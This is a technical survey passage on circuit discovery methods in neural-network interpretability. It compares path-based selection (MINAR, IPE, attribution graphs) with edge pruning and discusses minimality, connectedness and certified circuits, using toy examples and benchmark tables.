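They built circuits from 10 to 3,000 seeds. EAP, EAP-IG and WeightGrad all did better than weight size on most tasks, and WeightGrad often did best. This is surprising for such a simple method, but WeightGrad has much in common with EAP. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to a weight is the sending neuron's activation multiplied by the slope of the loss at the receiving neuron. EAP uses the change in the activation instead. The corrupted inputs in this experiment were all zeros, so the change may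 often have been close to the activation itself.

With 500 seeds, each circuit contained less than 1% of the graph's edges, or fewer than 998. Completing the paths therefore added fewer than 500 edges to the 500 seeds. This modest increase suggests that many seeds joined paths already in the circuit.

The circuits for the Dijkstra, Prim and Bellman–Ford algorithms overlapped strongly. So did those for depth-first search and the two algorithms that look for weak spots in the graph, which normally rely on depth-first search. The overlap makes sense given what the algorithms share, although some of it could come from edges that MINAR added only as links.

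### An untested selection rule

He et al. compare four scoring methods but always use the same selection rule. They don't report what top-k or greedy selection would find with the same scores, so their experiments can't show that building from complete paths gives more faithful circuits than selecting edges and cleaning up afterward. In the sparse shortest-path network, taking the ten highest-scoring edges might have produced the same circuit with no cleanup.

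Another paper offers encouraging but indirect evidence on this question. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) built circuits from the same scores in two versions of GPT-2 small, once with top-k selection and once with a greedy rule that keeps the circuit connected. On the indirect-object task with EAP-IG scores, top-k selection gave areas under the faithfulness curve of 0.87 and 0.60 for the two versions, and the greedy rule increased the area by 0.81. A circuit that was perfectly faithful at every size would have an area of about 10.4.

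The gain may come mainly from very small circuits. Elimadi plotted circuit size on a logarithmic scale, so sizes from 1 to 64 edges take up 40% of the axis. The top-k circuits in that range all had negative faithfulness, which left a lot of room for improvement. The greedy rule also attaches edges to an existing circuit, whereas MINAR completes a path around each seed.

### Why a sum favours long paths

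Adding up scores along a path favors longer paths, a bias that He and colleagues do not discuss. Their scores are absolute values, so an extra edge can never lower a path's total. In a plain layered network this makes no difference, because all complete paths have the same number of edges. But when connections can skip layers, a long path through weak edges can score higher than a short path through strong ones.

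Suppose the seed edge *v*→*y* leads to the output and has a score of 8. A direct edge with a score of 5 connects the input *x* to *v*, and so does a detour through *p* and *q* whose three edges each score 2.

| Path | Scores | Sum | Mean | Weakest edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*→*v*→*y* | 5, 8 | 13 | 6.5 | 5 |
| *x*→*p*→*q*→*v*→*y* | 2, 2, 2, 8 | 14 | 3.5 | 2 |

MINAR would choose the detour and add three weak edges when one strong edge would be enough. Ranking paths by their mean edge score or by their weakest edge would select the direct route.

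The effect would be much larger in a transformer. An edge between two heads needs only two more edges to be on a complete path, but the longest paths in GPT-2 small pass through a head and the MLP in each of its 12 layers and have 25 edges. Replacing an edge *u*→*v* with a detour *u*→*w*→*v* raises a path's total score whenever the two new scores sum to more than the old one. Most edges in the model have scores close to zero, so such detours should be easy to find. Forty seeds could then bring in up to 1,000 edges, most of them weak.

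The bias is milder in the shortest-path network. A path can avoid an aggregation MLP by using the bypass for the point's own previous state, so complete paths have four, six or eight edges. The correct circuit for Bellman–Ford uses the eight-edge route. But the 17-edge version needs a bypass, and MINAR found it. The bias affects only the choice of links, so a short route can still enter the circuit if one of its own edges becomes a seed.

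Using the mean score would remove the reward for length but make the search harder. Whether a longer route into the seed edge raises the mean depends on the rest of the path, so the algorithm can't choose the two halves separately. It could instead store the best total for each possible number of edges, but in GPT-2 small this would take up to about 25 times as much work.

The mean can also err in the other direction, by favoring a short path over a longer, more active one. If a seed edge has a score of 9, completing the path with two edges that score 0 gives a mean of 3, while completing it with four edges that score 1.4 each gives a mean of 2.92. The mean would select the shorter path, whereas the sum would select the longer one, with a total of 14.6 against 9. Some preference for longer paths is therefore useful in transformers, where almost any component has a short connection to the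 input and output that may be inactive.

A third option is to choose the path whose weakest edge has the highest score. The same two passes work if *A* and *B* store the lowest score on the best route instead of the total. Adding an edge can never improve a path under this criterion, and an empty link ranks below any active route. In the example graph, the two routes from *s* to *c* have the same sum, 1 + 9 through *a* and 7 + 3 through *b*. The route through *b* is better under this criterion because its weakest edge scores 3, compared with 1 for the route through *a*.

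This criterion considers only the weakest edge, so it often produces ties. Every path through *a*→*c* must include *s*→*a*, which has a score of 1, so the rest of the path matters only if it contains an even weaker edge. The sum could break ties. A more serious weakness is that a single error can rule out the right path. If EAP gives the edge from the embeddings to GPT-2 small's first MLP a score near zero, the algorithm will avoid that edge whenever it can find another path.

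## Scoring whole paths instead of edges

MINAR, the method for graph neural networks, builds its paths from the scores of single edges. An edge score combines the effects of every path that uses the edge. When a researcher patches the edge from *u* to *v*, the corrupted value reflects everything upstream of *u*, and the change in *v* spreads to everything downstream of *v*. EAP scores also mix paths, because the gradient at *v* sums the slopes along every path from *v* to the output.

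This can hide strong effects. Suppose node *b* copies the value of *a*, which is 2 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. The output is *b* + *c*, and *c* is always −0.9 times *b*. Patching *a*→*b* lowers the output only from 0.2 to 0, because the direct path from *b* to the output lowers it by 2 while the path through *c* raises it by 1.8.

Similar cancellation occurs in real language models. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) compared each node's total effect with its direct effect, which skips all later components. Two of the MLP nodes that gradient estimates had underestimated most had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, so the other paths must have cancelled most of the direct effect. When two large effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one of them can make the estimated total close to zero. Kramár and colleagues reduce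 the problem by blocking the gradient at one layer at a time and averaging the magnitudes of the resulting estimates. This separates some of the paths but requires one backward pass per layer.

### Path patching by hand

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate a head's direct effect on a later component from its effects through other heads. To measure the effect of a sender head *h* on a receiver *r*, they run the model four times:

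1. Run the clean and corrupted sentences and record every head's output.
2. Run the clean sentence again with *h* set to its corrupted output and all other heads held at their clean outputs. Let the MLPs recompute, and record the input that *r* would receive.
3. Run the clean sentence once more with that recorded input at *r*, let everything after *r* recompute, and measure the change in the logit difference.

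Holding the other heads fixed excludes every route from *h* to *r* that passes through one of them, but multiple routes can remain because the signal can pass through or skip each MLP on the way. A head in GPT-2 small's first layer can reach the logits by 2¹², or 4,096, such routes. If the receiver is a component before the logits, its change also spreads along every route from the receiver to the output.

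Path patching leaves much of the search to the researcher. Wang and colleagues began with the logits as the receiver and found three heads that strongly raised the logit difference. Their attention patterns suggested that these heads copy the name "Mary". The researchers then had to choose which of the heads' inputs to trace next. They set aside the values, because the heads seemed to copy what they read, and the keys, because "Mary" comes too early in the sentence to carry much information about the task. They traced the queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. Each further round required similar judgements about which receivers to test and which effects were large enough to matter.

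Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the technique to any set of complete paths. They copy each shared part of the graph until every path has its own copy of the input. A network with two layers and skip connections, for example, computes

output = *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*) + *x*) + *f*₀(*x*) + *x*.

It has four paths, so the expanded version has four inputs:

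output = *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*₃) + *x*₂) + *f*₀(*x*₁) + *x*₀.

Setting *x*₃ to the corrupted input and the rest to the clean input removes only the path through both layers. A set of paths can also be more specific than a set of edges. If a circuit includes two edges into a node and two edges out of it, it includes all four paths through that node, whereas a set of paths can include just two of them.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this on induction, the tendency to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. In a two-layer model made only of attention heads, the paths from the simplest standard explanation accounted for 28.2% of the effect of two induction heads. Three rounds of additions, each based on attention patterns or words where the hypothesis made large errors, raised this to 73.5%. They describe generating hypotheses as "labor intensive" and leave an automated search over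 paths to future work. They did try a quick greedy search over heads on a number-completion task. Keeping eight of GPT-2 small's 144 heads recovered 98.0% of the loss, but the search did not choose between the paths through those heads.

### Removing heads before the search

*APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) replaces the researcher's judgements with a numerical rule and shortens the search. Its automatic version of path patching keeps a sender head if the head's effect is large enough compared with the mean and spread of all the effects. The cut-off is stricter for earlier layers. The heads it keeps become the next receivers.

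Accelerated path patching (APP) first uses two scores to prune the set of heads it searches. The first score, FLAP, uses the size of a head's weights and activations, and it can miss heads that respond only to a particular pattern. To catch those, the second score uses the difference between a head's activations on clean and corrupted inputs, but it misses important heads that behave alike on both. APP therefore keeps all the heads that either score selects and runs automatic path patching on them.

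The pruning removed 56% of the heads on average, and APP needed 60% to 93% less computation than path patching on the whole model. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, APP found 18 of the 21 heads that the full search found, and its circuit restored 82% of the logit difference, compared with 97% for the full search. In GPT-2 large, APP found only 92 of 193 heads and restored 68%, compared with 93%. Across four models and five tasks, APP restored 70% on average and the full search restored 76%.

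The first stage limits how much of the circuit APP can find, just as filtering edges before pruning does. Andersen and colleagues also search only for heads, although some tasks depend heavily on MLPs. APP reduces the compute needed to measure links between senders and receivers, but it does not measure complete paths.

### Following one path through the network

Even a small model has too many complete paths to measure them all. *Skill Path* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists 26 routes through each layer of GPT-2 small. A path can skip the layer or pass through one of the 12 heads, the MLP, or one of the heads and then the MLP. With 12 layers, this gives 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, complete paths. The earlier figure of 74¹² is higher because it counts each head's query, key and value inputs separately. A computer that scored a million paths per second would need about 3,000 years to score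 even the smaller number. The single edge from the sixth layer's MLP to the seventh layer's MLP lies on about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ of these paths.

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, search for the strongest paths instead. Their method, Isolating Path Effects (IPE), passes a change along one path and leaves everything else as it was in the clean run. Let *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ be the clean inputs to three nodes on a path, *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ the functions the nodes compute, and *x*′₁ the first node's corrupted input. The changes in the nodes' outputs are

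Δ₁ = *f*₁(*x*′₁) − *f*₁(*x*₁),

Δ₂ = *f*₂(*x*₂ + Δ₁) − *f*₂(*x*₂),

Δ₃ = *f*₃(*x*₃ + Δ₂) − *f*₃(*x*₃).

Adding Δ₃ to the clean residual stream just before the logits gives the effect of the path. In edge patching, the change in the second node would also reach every other node that reads from it. IPE reruns only the nodes on the path, so it doesn't need a full pass through the model. A version without corrupted inputs removes the first node's output, which makes Δ₁ equal to −*f*₁(*x*₁).

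This gives the same result as corrupting one input copy in the expanded graph of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. What IPE adds is an automatic search:

1. Start at the logits.
2. Extend each partial path backwards by every node that feeds its first node. Score each extension by replacing the new node's whole output along that route.
3. Discard any extension that scores below a threshold. Save those that have reached the embeddings, and repeat step 2 for the rest.

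With corrupted inputs, the score is the average of the relative rise in the probability of the corrupted sentence's answer and the relative fall in the probability of the original answer. Brunello and colleagues also considered searching forwards from the embeddings, but scoring incomplete paths exactly in that direction would have required a full pass through the model for each one. A gradient approximation took less compute but did poorly in the lowest layers, where a forward search begins.

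### When a longer path matters more

The backward search is safe only if extending a partial path never increases its contribution. Brunello and colleagues assume this because longer paths tend to have less influence on the prediction. But exceptions are possible, and the search can miss a strong complete path if it discards a weak partial one.

Suppose node *v* adds a message of 3 from *p* to a message of −2.9 from *q* and sends the total, 0.1, to the output. Removing *v*'s message changes the output by 0.1, while removing *p*'s message changes it by 3. With a threshold of 0.5, the search discards the partial path from *v* and never tests *p* or *q*. The assumption therefore fails whenever large messages nearly cancel at a node.

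Kramár and colleagues' measurements make such failures plausible, but they measured cancellation between a node's different routes to the output, not between the messages arriving at a node in the middle of a path. Scoring the extensions of a random sample of discarded partial paths would show how often IPE misses something. Whether a missed pair matters also depends on the purpose of the circuit. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues count sets of paths that cancel as unimportant because leaving out the whole set barely changes the behaviour, but they warn that the cancellation may depend on the inputs tested.

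IPE can miss paths even when its assumption holds. At an OR gate, the partial path from the gate to the output passes the threshold, but both extensions score zero, so the search never reaches the embeddings. Scoring complete paths one at a time therefore does not solve redundancy, which sequential pruning handles better.

*Skill Path* defines a path's contribution differently. Chen and colleagues divide an MLP's output into what it would produce from each input alone, plus a compensation term for the interaction between them:

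mlp(attn(*X*) + *X*) = mlp(attn(*X*)) + mlp(*X*) + compensation.

Here *X* is the layer's input and attn(*X*) is the output of its attention heads. The same division can be applied to the AND and OR gates from the earlier toy models, in which each input sends 1:

| Gate | Fall in output after removing one input | Output from one input alone | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | −1 |

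The two measures disagree completely about which inputs matter. In a nonlinear network, a path's contribution has no single correct value because it depends on the signals the other paths are carrying.

To find important paths, Chen and colleagues first run ACDC on small groups of examples, then look for paths that appear in the circuits for the original text but not in those for two altered versions. When they removed the roughly 300 to 600 paths they found for skills such as induction, GPT-2 small almost never gave its original answer. Removing 500 random paths had much less effect. This supports their choice of paths, but they can only consider a path if ACDC keeps all of its edges, so the method still depends on decisions about single edges.

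### Strong results on GPT-2, weak ones on Qwen

With a threshold of 0.0001, IPE recovered 97.5% of the nodes and 47.6% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. Brunello and colleagues attribute the gap to the much larger number of possible edges. Different definitions of an edge may also contribute, because Wang and colleagues counted a route from one head to another through MLPs as a direct link, while IPE treats the MLPs as separate nodes. The high share of nodes is not strong evidence on its own, since lowering the threshold adds more of the model to the circuit, and a circuit containing every node would score 100%.

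The table shows results from the MIB benchmark for the indirect-object task, where a higher CPR and a lower CMD are better.

| Method | GPT-2 small: CPR | CMD | Qwen-2.5: CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Edge activation patching | 2.30 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| EAP-IG, blending internal values | 1.82 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.01 |
| IPE, removing messages | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
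| IPE, corrupted inputs | 2.24 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

On GPT-2 small, IPE with corrupted inputs was among the best methods, but exact patching of single edges did at least as well, so the result does not show an advantage from separating the paths. IPE did much worse when it removed messages altogether, perhaps because the benchmark replaces values with corrupted ones.

On Qwen-2.5, both versions were only somewhat better than random. Brunello and colleagues suggest that IPE found too few edges for a model of that size. Qwen-2.5 has more layers and therefore many more possible paths, and the search keeps returning to the same edges and adds few new ones. Their tests on GPT-2 small support this explanation. As they lowered the threshold, the number of paths per new edge and the computation required both grew exponentially. They did not report a more thorough search on Qwen-2.5, which would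 test the explanation directly.

The benchmark also prevents testing path scoring on its own because it requires a ranking of edges. Brunello and colleagues give each edge the total score of all the selected paths that use it. This recombines the paths that IPE separated, and selecting edges by these totals can disconnect them. A node's incoming totals always add up to its outgoing totals, but one strong outgoing edge may depend on many weak incoming ones. If ten paths with a score of 1 enter a node by different edges and leave by the same one, the outgoing edge gets 10 and each incoming edge gets 1. Top-k selection could then keep the outgoing edge and drop all the incoming ones.

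### Adding up all the paths

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) avoids the search by calculating the combined strength of all paths at once. It builds an attribution graph, which describes how a model produces its output for a single prompt. It replaces the MLPs with a trained substitute made of features, units that often respond to a recognizable concept. The graph's nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the possible output tokens, and error nodes for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce. It also holds the attention patterns fixed, so one feature's direct effect on another is linear.

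To measure influence, they take the absolute value of each edge's weight and divide it by the total for all edges into the same node. Each edge then has a share between 0 and 1. Let *A* be the matrix of these shares, with a row for each receiving node and a column for each sending node. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The matrix

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

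adds up the strengths of all paths between each pair of nodes, where *I* is the identity matrix. *SCAN* (2026), which uses the same series to find circuits for editing a model's knowledge, explains the second term. An entry of *A*² multiplies the two edges of every two-step path between a pair of nodes and adds up the results. Each higher power does the same for paths one step longer. Because the graph has no cycles, the powers become zero beyond its longest path, so the sum is finite.

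The example graph with input *s* and output *t* shows how this changes the ranking, if its edge scores are weights between neighbouring nodes. The influence of *t* is set to 1, and an edge's influence is its share multiplied by the influence of the node it enters.

| Edge | Weight | Share of input | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s*→*a* | 1 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| *s*→*b* | 7 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| *a*→*c* | 9 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
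| *a*→*d* | 2 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| *b*→*c* | 3 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| *b*→*d* | 4 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| *c*→*t* | 6 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| *d*→*t* | 8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The edge *s*→*a* moves from last place to second because it supplies all of *a*'s input. The six most influential edges, which include *a*→*c*, form two complete paths. Ranking by the original scores kept *a*→*c* connected only when the circuit contained all eight edges.

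The calculation needs weights that describe how much one node contributes to the next. EAP scores are unsuitable because each one already includes the receiving node's effect on the output, so multiplying them along a path would count the later steps more than once.

Ameisen and colleagues use influence to prune the graph in two stages. They first rank the nodes by their influence on the output tokens, weighting each token by its probability, and keep the top nodes that account for about 80% of the total. They then rank the edges between the remaining nodes in the same way and keep those that account for about 98% of the total. They chose both thresholds by hand to make the graphs readable. The pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. For one prompt, a node threshold of 80% left 55 nodes and a threshold of 95% left 236.

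Neither stage checks for complete paths. As with the totals from IPE, a node may be influential even if no single edge into it is, so pruning can still leave it without parents. Paths can also begin at an error node, which has no incoming edges, so a feature may be connected to the output but not to the prompt.

Using absolute values prevents strong paths from cancelling, but it can overstate their combined effect. In the opening example, where *b* affects the output both directly and through *c*, node *b* has an influence of 1, the highest possible value, although patching its input changes the output by only 0.2. When Ameisen and colleagues removed features on 20 prompts, a feature's influence on the output predicted the effect of removing it better than its direct edge to the output did. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and the measured effect was 0.72, which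 supports using influence as a rough guide to what matters.

Fixed attention patterns are a more serious limitation for the indirect-object task. The S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing which tokens later heads attend to, and an attribution graph omits such effects. It can show which information moved between tokens but not why.

*DifFRACT* (2026) uses the same matrix to prune graphs for diffusion models, which commonly generate images. Before pruning, these graphs typically have about a thousand nodes and 100,000 edges.

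### Tracing routes back from the output

Information flow routes, which the benchmark treats as a way of scoring edges, also came with their own selection rule. In the method of Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, each node is the model's representation of one token at a certain depth, and the edges are the operations that produce it. If a representation *y* is the sum of several messages, the closeness of a message *z* to *y* is

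closeness(*z*, *y*) = max(‖*y*‖ − ‖*z* − *y*‖, 0),

where ‖ ‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing by the total closeness of all messages into *y* gives each edge's importance. The search starts at the final representation, keeps every incoming edge whose importance exceeds a threshold, and repeats this at the nodes those edges come from.

Attribution graphs use similar shares, but Ameisen and colleagues multiply them along a path, whereas Ferrando and Voita compare each share with the threshold separately. With a threshold of 0.04, Ferrando and Voita's rule would keep a route of five edges with shares of 0.3 each, although the product of those shares is only about 0.002. Their rule can therefore keep long routes that contribute little to the output.

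Like backward greedy selection, this search can leave a node without parents. A node that receives 30 equal messages would lose all of them at a threshold of 0.04, since each has a share of about 0.033. This is probably rare, because the previous representation of the same token usually supplies a large share. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) prunes the edges between each pair of layers separately, so it has to extract a connected subgraph afterwards.

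Ferrando and Voita's method needs only one pass through the model and no corrupted inputs. On 50 indirect-object sentences, it took 5 seconds, compared with a reported 8 minutes for ACDC. The routes in GPT-2 small contained mostly heads from the hand-found circuit, plus several others that were active in almost every sentence. Those extra heads were important for the prediction but not specific to the task, and they disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for sentences with three different names.

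This difference helps explain why information flow routes had a CPR of only 0.58 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, while IPE with corrupted inputs had 2.24. The benchmark measures what distinguishes the clean sentence from the corrupted one, so heads that function the same way on both add to the circuit's size without improving its score.

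## Whether a minimal circuit is already connected

Building a circuit from complete paths guarantees that it is connected, but some of its edges may be unnecessary for the behaviour. Pruning can instead guarantee minimality, meaning that removing parts of the circuit would make it unfaithful. If every minimal circuit were connected, a thorough pruning method would not need a separate rule for connecting edges. Whether minimal circuits are connected depends on the kind of minimality and on the values that replace the removed edges.

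### Four forms of minimality

Hadad and colleagues define minimality relative to a pass-or-fail faithfulness test that the full model always passes, such as whether a circuit's divergence from the full model stays below a threshold.

They illustrate their definitions with a network that has two binary inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and six nodes. Node *v*₁ copies *x*₂, while *v*₂ and *v*₃ copy *x*₁. Nodes *v*₄ and *v*₅ compute *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. Node *v*₆ computes *x*₂ XOR *x*₂, which is always 0. The network's output is the XOR of all six nodes. Equal values cancel, so *v*₂ cancels *v*₃, *v*₄ cancels *v*₅, and the output is *x*₂. A removed node contributes 0, and a circuit passes the test if its output equals *x*₂ for every input.

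| Form | Requirement for a circuit that passes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is essential: removing it makes the circuit fail | *v*₁, *v*₆ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component makes the circuit fail | *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside it passes | *v*₂, *v*₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No circuit with fewer components passes | *v*₁ |

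The first circuit needs *v*₁ but not *v*₆. In the second, removing *v*₂ or *v*₃ alone leaves an unmatched *x*₁, but removing both leaves *v*₁, which passes. In the third, neither node works without the other, although *v*₁ could work alone.

Hadad and colleagues use the circuit of *v*₁ to *v*₅ as their example of quasi-minimality and don't describe it as minimal in any stricter sense. It is also locally minimal, because removing any one of its nodes changes the output. But {*v*₁} alone is also a circuit, so a locally minimal circuit can be five times as large as necessary. There can also be more than one minimal circuit. Here {*v*₁}, {*v*₂, *v*₄} and {*v*₃, *v*₅} are all subset-minimal and have no nodes in common.

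The weakest form is quasi-minimality, which Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proposed in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* as a feasible goal after proving that stronger ones are generally intractable. They call the essential component of a quasi-minimal circuit a "breaking point". They consider ACDC well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to solve the harder problem of finding minimal ones. This would explain why ACDC's circuits can contain many parts that the behaviour does not need.

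### Three searches and their costs

Hadad and colleagues match these forms of minimality to search algorithms, and measure how much computation each algorithm needs by how often it has to run the faithfulness test.

Binary search puts the components in a fixed order and removes the first half. If the remaining circuit passes, the search removes more components, and otherwise it removes fewer. It stops when the circuit passes but removing the next component in the order, called the breaking point, makes it fail.

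A single pass tests each component once and removes it if the circuit still meets the criterion without it. The pass reaches a quasi-minimal circuit along the way, but the circuit it returns may not be quasi-minimal. The third algorithm repeats these passes until one removes nothing, which guarantees that the final circuit is locally minimal.

| Search | Tests for *n* components | Tests for GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges |
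|---|---|---|
| Binary search | about log₂ *n* | 15 |
| Single pass | *n* | 32,491 |
| Repeated passes | up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2 | up to 528 million |

More tests do not always give a smaller circuit. A single pass over the XOR nodes in order from *v*₆ to *v*₁ removes only *v*₆, and further passes remove nothing more. Binary search in the same order first removes *v*₆, *v*₅ and *v*₄ together. The remaining circuit passes because *v*₄ and *v*₅ cancel, and the search ends after two tests, leaving only three nodes. But in the opposite order, both tests fail and binary search returns the whole network.

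### When a single pass is enough

A single pass guarantees a subset-minimal circuit if the faithfulness test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a circuit that passes the test can never make it fail.

To see why, suppose the final circuit *C* contains a smaller circuit *C*′ that also passes. Choose a component that is in *C* but not in *C*′. The search kept this component because the circuit at that stage failed without it. The circuit that failed contained all of *C*′, since the search only removes components. By monotonicity it should have passed, which is a contradiction.

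Ordinary faithfulness tests are not monotonic, so a circuit that passes can fail when a component is added. In the XOR network, *v*₁ passes alone but fails when *v*₂ is added. In GPT-2 small, adding a head that lowers the logit of the correct name can move a faithful circuit's performance away from the full model's.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, found a similar effect in image classifiers. They built a circuit for each of 100 image classes and measured its accuracy on pictures of that class. In ResNet-101, ordinary top-k circuits with 70% of the components averaged 83% accuracy, compared with 78% for the full network, so the full network would fail a test that required 80%. Anani and colleagues suggest that larger circuits bring in features of competing classes. In GPT-2 small, accuracy levelled off instead of falling as circuits grew.

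Hadad and colleagues construct a test in which the circuit must stay close to the model for every input in a continuous region, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given photo, whichever input from a second region supplies the values outside the circuit. The test is monotonic if the second region contains the first and replacement values can be mixed freely. Mixing freely means that if different components take their values from different inputs, a single input in the second region can produce the whole combination. Adding a component to a circuit that passes then cannot make it fail, because the smaller circuit already had to pass the test with the value that this component computes.

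Free mixing is hard to satisfy. For example, it fails when two neurons compute the same function, because no input can set one to 0 and the other to 1. Hadad and colleagues chose regions that satisfy the first condition in their experiments, but they don't report checking the second.

A monotonic test also lets us search for the smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues define a blocking set, which for a monotonic test is any set of components whose removal makes the full model fail. Every circuit that passes must include at least one member of every blocking set. The smallest set that does so is a cardinally minimal circuit.

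Suppose a behaviour needs edge *a* and either *b* or *c*. Removing edges one at a time breaks the behaviour only for *a*, so {*a*} is a blocking set and the circuit needs at least one edge. Because *a* alone fails, the search moves on to pairs and finds another blocking set, {*b*, *c*}. The smallest circuits with an edge from each set are {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *c*}, and both preserve the behaviour. A search that stops early still gives a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. Trying every set of up to three components takes 6,579 tests for a network with 34 neurons, but about 5.7 trillion for the edges of GPT-2 small.

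### Why a loose edge fails the test of local minimality

When the replacement values come from a single corrupted run, every locally minimal circuit is connected. Suppose a circuit contains an edge that lies on no complete path inside it.

As in clean-up, removing a loose edge doesn't change the output, because the edge either carries the same value as in the corrupted run or leads to nothing that reaches the output. The smaller circuit therefore also passes. But removing any edge from a locally minimal circuit makes it fail, so it can't contain a loose edge.

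The proof works for any test that depends only on the model's outputs, even if the test isn't monotonic. It also covers subset-minimal and cardinally minimal circuits, since both are locally minimal. It doesn't cover quasi-minimal circuits, which need only one essential component and can have any number of loose edges.

A similar argument applies to the definition of minimality that Wang and colleagues used for their indirect-object circuit. For each node, they require that removing some set of the circuit's other nodes makes that node matter. Niels and Iván illustrate this in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* with a node that has a backup. A circuit with both nodes is not locally minimal, because neither is essential while the other is present. It still meets Wang and colleagues' definition, because each node matters once the other is removed.

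Removing other nodes cannot put a node on a complete path, so a node that lies on none can never matter in this sense. When the replacement values come from a single corrupted run, circuits that meet this looser definition are therefore also connected, and they can keep backup nodes that local minimality would exclude. The argument does not hold for average values, which Wang and colleagues used as replacements.

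### Where the link breaks

Niels and Iván give an example of what can go wrong when researchers replace missing values with zeros. Node *A* performs the task, while two other nodes always send +1 and −1. The output is the sum of all three. Removing either constant alone makes the output wrong, so the circuit is locally minimal, even though removing both would change nothing. If the constants come from the nodes' own biases, the circuit needs no edges into these nodes, so neither has a parent.

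If removed nodes took their values from a corrupted run, each constant would be replaced by itself, and a search could remove the two nodes one at a time. If removed nodes are set to zero, even the strongest form of minimality, the smallest possible circuit, does not guarantee connectedness. For example, if the output needed the +1, the smallest circuit would include the node that supplies it, which has no parents. Replacing removed nodes with their average values can cause the same problem.

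Niels and Iván also point out that minimality depends on how finely the graph divides the network. If the two constants form a single node that always sends 0, removing it has no effect, so the full circuit is no longer minimal.

A single pass can also leave loose edges, even when the replacement values come from a corrupted run. Suppose nodes *c* and *d* both copy node *a*, which is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. The output *t* is *c* minus *d*, so the two routes cancel. The only edge into *a* is *s*→*a*, and the test allows the output to change by at most 0.5.

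The search works backwards from the output. It keeps *c*→*t*, *d*→*t*, *a*→*c* and *a*→*d*, because removing any one of them changes the output by 1. It then removes *s*→*a*, because doing so disables both routes from *a* to *t* and leaves the output unchanged. This leaves four edges and no edge into *a*, and a second pass would remove all four.

This can't happen with a monotonic test, since a single pass then gives a subset-minimal circuit. ACDC can also disconnect a node by accepting many small losses. Repeating ACDC until it removes nothing more would make its circuits connected, because removing a disconnected edge causes no loss.

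### Connected but not minimal

Conversely, a connected circuit need not be quasi-minimal, or minimal in any stronger sense. In the XOR network, *v*₆ lies on a complete path from *x*₂ to the output, but it always sends 0. The circuit {*v*₁, *v*₆} is therefore connected but not locally minimal.

Connectedness matters to He and colleagues because it ensures that a circuit can run as a subnetwork of the original model. But a connected circuit may still include parts that the model's behaviour doesn't depend on. Shi and colleagues tested whether six published circuits preserved the behaviour, localized it, and were minimal. Circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand met these criteria, while circuits discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

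Local minimality is the stronger guarantee when replacement values come from a corrupted run. But clean-up makes a circuit connected with much less compute, because it doesn't require running the model.

### Certified circuits in image models

Hadad and colleagues tested their algorithms on four small vision networks. One recognizes handwritten digits (MNIST), one recognizes traffic signs (GTSRB), one recognizes everyday objects (CIFAR-10), and the fourth (TaxiNet) helps steer an aircraft on the ground. The components were neurons in the digit network and, in the other three, convolutional filters, which detect patterns in an image. The networks had between 8 and 72 components.

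For each network, Hadad and colleagues built at least 100 circuits, each from three images, using a single pass and replacing removed components with zeros. One version of the search checked only that the circuit's output was close enough to the model's on the three images. The other used a verifier, a program that proves properties of neural networks, to show that the outputs stayed close for every possible small change to the pixels. They joined the circuit and the full model into one network with a shared input so that the verifier could bound the difference between the two outputs.

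They then used the verifier to check how many circuits of each kind were robust to small changes. The table gives average sizes and times.

| Network | Sampled: components | Time | Robust | Certified: components | Time | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 0.23 s | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min | 100% |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 0.31 s | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min | 100% |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 0.11 s | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min | 100% |
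| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 0.01 s | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min | 100% |

The certified circuits are robust by construction, since the search removes a component only if the circuit still passes verification without it. It is more informative that most circuits checked on samples were not robust, and that robustness took at most about three extra components on average. Both results depend on the size of the allowed changes. When Hadad and colleagues let each pixel in the digit images change five times as much, none of the sampled circuits was robust, and the certified ones grew to an average of 29 of the network's 34 neurons.

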